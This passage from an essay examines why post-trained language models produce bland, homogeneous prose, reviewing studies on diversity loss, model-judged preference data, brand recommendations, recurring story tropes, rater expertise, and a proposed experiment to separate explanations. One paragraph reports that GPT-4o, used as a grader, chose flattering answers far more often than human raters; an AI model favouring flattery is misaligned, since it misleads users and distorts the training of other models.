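The results for emotion are less clear. Conflict was the main emotion in about 20% of sentences in the *New Yorker* endings, 47% in the base model's and 7.5% in the final model's. Li and colleagues write that the final model ended up further from the human stories than the base model. By their own figures, though, it ended up closer on conflict, about 12 points below the human rate, while the base model was 27 points above it. Post-training made the endings calmer, but no readers judged them, so we don't know whether anyone would have found them dull.

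In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) traced how smaller Olmo 3 models lost variety during post-training. They collected 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Model | Demonstrations | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
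|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Training on demonstrations caused the biggest loss of variety in both fully trained models. Two other language models had written the demonstrations used to train Think. Instruct continued from Think's first stage but learned from a wider range of sources, and it regained some of the lost variety. A model can therefore lose most of its variety before it is trained on comparisons between answers.

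Less variety can come with better answers. In creative writing, the 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 different ones for the base model and only 2.6 for the fully trained models, but a model grader preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The models trained only by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety, and their stories were preferred about half the time. On tasks with checkable answers, part of the lost variety was mistakes that the models had stopped making.

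### How much of the feedback comes from people

Olmo's developers publish their post-training data, and very little of the feedback in it comes directly from human raters. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) reports that a language model judged half of the preference pairs for Olmo 3. In the other half, the preferred answer came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, so nobody had to judge them. For Tulu 3, an earlier set of models from the same institute, GPT-4o rated answers from a pool of 22 models.

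Preference training changed which brands some models recommended. Parikh asked 102 models to name a brand and to recommend one. For running shoes, they usually named Nike but recommended Brooks, and in 26 of 42 categories the models' most common final recommendation differed from the brand they most often named. In three open models with a saved version from each training stage, preference training made the recommended brand 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to be chosen over the better-known one. Yet a search for relevant requests in 260,000 preference pairs for Olmo 3 found only three preferred answers that named the recommended brand first, and one rejected answer that did so.

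Preference training tended to raise the brands that were less obvious choices for the base model, which fits poorly with the idea that models become predictable because raters like what is familiar. The models still converged on the same brand, but it was Brooks instead of Nike. The base models already favoured the recommended brand when a sentence was phrased as advice, so post-training strengthened an existing association. The evidence on which stage of training caused the change is mixed, because one of the three models changed its sampled answers only during reinforcement learning.

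Human raters may still have influenced Tulu indirectly. Developers trained GPT-4o partly on human judgements, so when it labels data for Tulu, it can pass on patterns it learned from people. Where GPT-4o and Tulu's base model favoured different brands, preference training moved Tulu towards GPT-4o's choice by about 8 points, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 14. But in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o chose flattering answers much more often than human raters did. Some of what looks like the influence of raters' preferences on a newer model may therefore come from a model grader that exaggerates those preferences.

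Written principles are another source of feedback. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers using a list of principles. Its judgements replace human comparisons about harmfulness, but people still compare answers for helpfulness. If the list includes a principle of balance on political questions, a model trained this way can learn to avoid giving opinions on them, even if every rater would have liked one. In that case, the principles and the people who wrote them explain the bland answer.

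Rewards for checkable answers, such as a correct solution to a maths problem, can also change how a model talks. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports scores after each stage of training on several tests, including AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges answers to everyday requests. Preference training raised the 32-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval score from 69.1 to 78.6. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 74.2, and a much longer run lowered it to 69.1, erasing the gain from preference training, while maths scores kept rising. The smaller Think model's AlpacaEval score, however, rose slightly during reinforcement learning.

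Olmo may not be representative of the big commercial models, whose developers can afford many more human comparisons. Meta collected over a million for Llama 2, and OpenAI used ratings from ChatGPT's users in the GPT-4o update of April 2025. These examples show that developers train widely used models on human judgements, but not how large a share of the training those judgements make up. Even a count of comparisons wouldn't show how much they affect a model's behaviour, since a small amount of data near the end of training can have a large effect.

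### Who the raters were and what they favoured

It is easier to show that many raters lacked expertise than that they rushed. *REALM* (2026) describes the people who produce demonstration data as crowd workers whose expertise and attention vary, and says that most developers combine their labels by majority vote without recording who gave each one. But it relies on papers from 2022, including the one on InstructGPT, whose raters OpenAI had screened. Lambert, who helps train Olmo, says in *Why AI writing is mid*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that companies often pay data workers per item, which discourages them from spending time on a rich, complex answer.

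Hurried, untrained judgement is probably most common in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Paid raters are more varied, and some are now professionals hired for work in their own fields.

The poetry contests give some support to the claim that ordinary raters favour safe writing. People tended to prefer poems that other people had found pleasant (a correlation of 0.34), and their preferences had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). The base model's poems ranked worst of the three models' for preference, with a median place of 10.5 out of 15, although one of them won a contest outright. A post-trained model's poem described coffee as "a soothing friend", while the base model wrote about neurotransmitters going insane.

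Haste is unlikely to explain the preference, because these poems were four lines long and anyone can read that properly in a few seconds. The same crowd workers might still have had the same preference if they had taken all afternoon. Giving raters more time would help them catch errors they overlook, such as a false claim in a confident answer, but it may not change their real tastes.

The evidence also varies by trait. Raters' preference for longer answers is well documented, and reward models clearly learn it. The one direct test of whether raters prefer the words that models overuse found a preference so slight that it may not exist. It seems possible to explain the contents of models' stories without any rater preference.

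Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as plain as "Write a story". Half the stories had a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. At least one of 11 words, such as "lighthouse", "Elias" and "clockmaker", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in these stories as in contemporary novels.

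Hamilton and Mimno searched Olmo 3's post-training data for the source. About 4% of the stories in it contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3% in the demonstrations, 8% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. This rise could mean that the later stages taught the model to write about lighthouses. But they counted only the preferred answer in each preference pair, and preference training works on the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the rejected stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, training on the pairs would have done little to make the model favour them.

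Hamilton and Mimno suspect a different cause. Many of the other stories in the data were fan fiction or had adult content, which developers train models to avoid, so quiet stories about an old man in a lighthouse may be what is left. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by relaxing those restrictions in an otherwise identical training run and checking whether the lighthouse stories disappear.

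### Other explanations for weak prose

Lambert and Sun both think that AI prose is poor for reasons that better raters wouldn't fully remove. In Interconnects, Lambert argues that style competes in training with many other goals, such as clarity and honesty, that are easier to measure. He says developers also average the tastes of many users, which removes quirks, and train models not to express strong opinions, although the best writing often does. He sees little money in fixing this, because customers pay for other things. He says GPT-4.5, for example, had fairly light post-training and wrote slightly better prose, but OpenAI soon withdrew it because it was slow and expensive to run.

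Sun's own explanation is that good writing is hard to evaluate, companies don't treat it as a priority, and it requires experience of real life. She considers evaluation the easiest of the three problems to overcome.

Each of these explanations predicts something that the rater explanation doesn't:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Competing goals | Prose improves when style counts for more in the reward, even with the same raters |
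| Averaged tastes | One reader's votes produce more distinctive prose than the pooled votes of many experts |
| Enforced neutrality | Opinion pieces suffer more than descriptions of a landscape, and looser rules on opinions help |
| No market or low priority | Companies that invest in prose get better prose, whoever their raters are |
| Hard to evaluate | Careful experts also give feedback that is too inconsistent to train on, until someone finds a better measure |
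| No lived experience | Giving the model somebody's real observations helps more than giving it better feedback |

The existing evidence fits several explanations. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on particular authors' books, trained readers slightly preferred its passages to human ones. That training had no competing goals, and it used one author's taste instead of an average. The model also worked from a summary of a scene that a real author had imagined, so it didn't need any experience of its own. The result suggests that language models can produce good sentences, but it doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

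A lack of lived experience could explain what is missing from the writing of both the base and post-trained models, but it can't explain why prose would get worse during post-training, since the base model has no lived experience either. Sun says her own non-fiction depends on talking to people and seeing things for herself. Feedback on a draft can't supply material from an interview that never took place.

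Lambert has also changed his emphasis. In a later Interconnects essay, *I wrote an AI textbook*, he says that writing is hard and lacks good training data, rather than simply being ignored. He found that models could write a good sentence for his book, but a whole chapter came out muddled, with errors that built up as the text went on. He also points out that a model asked for a great poem makes a minimal plan and writes it straight through. If that is part of the problem, having the same model write and revise several drafts should improve its work without new training. That improvement would be hard to explain if raters were the only cause.

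Lambert's account and the rater explanation overlap. He thinks most ChatGPT users want to take in information quickly, and that good writing slows them down. If so, a hurried rater who marks down a demanding paragraph might accurately reflect what hurried users want. The developer's mistake, if it is one, would be to apply that preference to short stories as well as to questions about tax.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

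A direct test would start four training runs from the same model and change only the feedback. Researchers would have the model write two answers to each of several thousand prompts, including factual questions and requests for stories and letters. They would recruit general readers and trained writers, then randomly give half of the readers and half of the writers one minute per pair and the rest as long as they wanted. All four groups would judge the same pairs for an hourly wage. The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's choices and a copy of the original model against each reward model.

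For any trait that a program or a careful reader can count, the result would give an estimate of how much the raters' circumstances matter:

share explained = (T_hurried − T_careful) / (T_hurried − T_start)

T_start is the amount of the trait in the starting model. T_hurried is the amount after feedback from general readers given one minute, and T_careful is the amount after feedback from trained writers given no time limit. Suppose the starting model uses 4 clichés per thousand words, and this rises to 12 with hurried feedback and 10 with careful feedback. The raters' haste and lack of training would explain (12 − 10) / (12 − 4), or a quarter of the increase. The rest would come from something both runs shared, such as the prompts, the training method or a fondness for clichés common to both groups. The other two groups would show whether time or training made the difference.

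Hurried votes are likely to contain more random error, so a language model trained on them might change less and use fewer clichés only because it had learned less. The researchers should compare models that have moved equally far from the starting model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They should also repeat each training run, because two runs on the same data can produce different results.

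Anyone who collects feedback from experts would need to check their expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether the word "they" was singular or plural. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, compared with 69.0% for other crowd workers and 80.8% for local students with training in the subject. The recruitment site may have described expertise unclearly, but self-reported expertise didn't identify people who were better at the task. A short test of the relevant skill would be safer.

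Two more runs would help to test the rival explanations. The first would use a single writer's votes, which should produce more distinctive prose if averaging is the cause. The second would use a language model as the judge, to show how far its preferences differ from people's.

The closest existing experiment, reported in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026), used no human raters. It used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that reflect opposite values, such as putting the individual or the group first. For each of three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4), the researchers trained copies on the same questions and varied only which side counted as the better answer.

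The models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, topics the researchers had left out of the training. They also tended to favour that side when they answered in their own words. With further training, they became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Extra training in recognising the two sides restored much of their ability to take the other side.

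Feedback that differs in only one respect can therefore greatly change a model's default manner, as the rater explanation requires. But the models became narrower even though the researchers' labels were perfectly consistent and free of haste and mistakes. Careful experts who all shared one taste could have the same effect. The study concerns values in multiple-choice questions, so the effect on prose could be quite different in size.

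Other studies vary the raters or their working conditions but do not measure the effect on the finished model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gave the same raters better tools and measured only the reward model. *MENLO* (2025), which studied whether models write like native speakers, used three raters from an outside vendor for each of 47 languages, all of whom had to pass a fluency test. For 43 of the languages it also used an expert, who received close training and gave reference labels to compare with the vendor's. Training one model on each set of labels would be a fairly small extra step and would test the effect of the raters' training, though not of their time. The researchers would also need new experts, because the original ones had commented on the guidelines.
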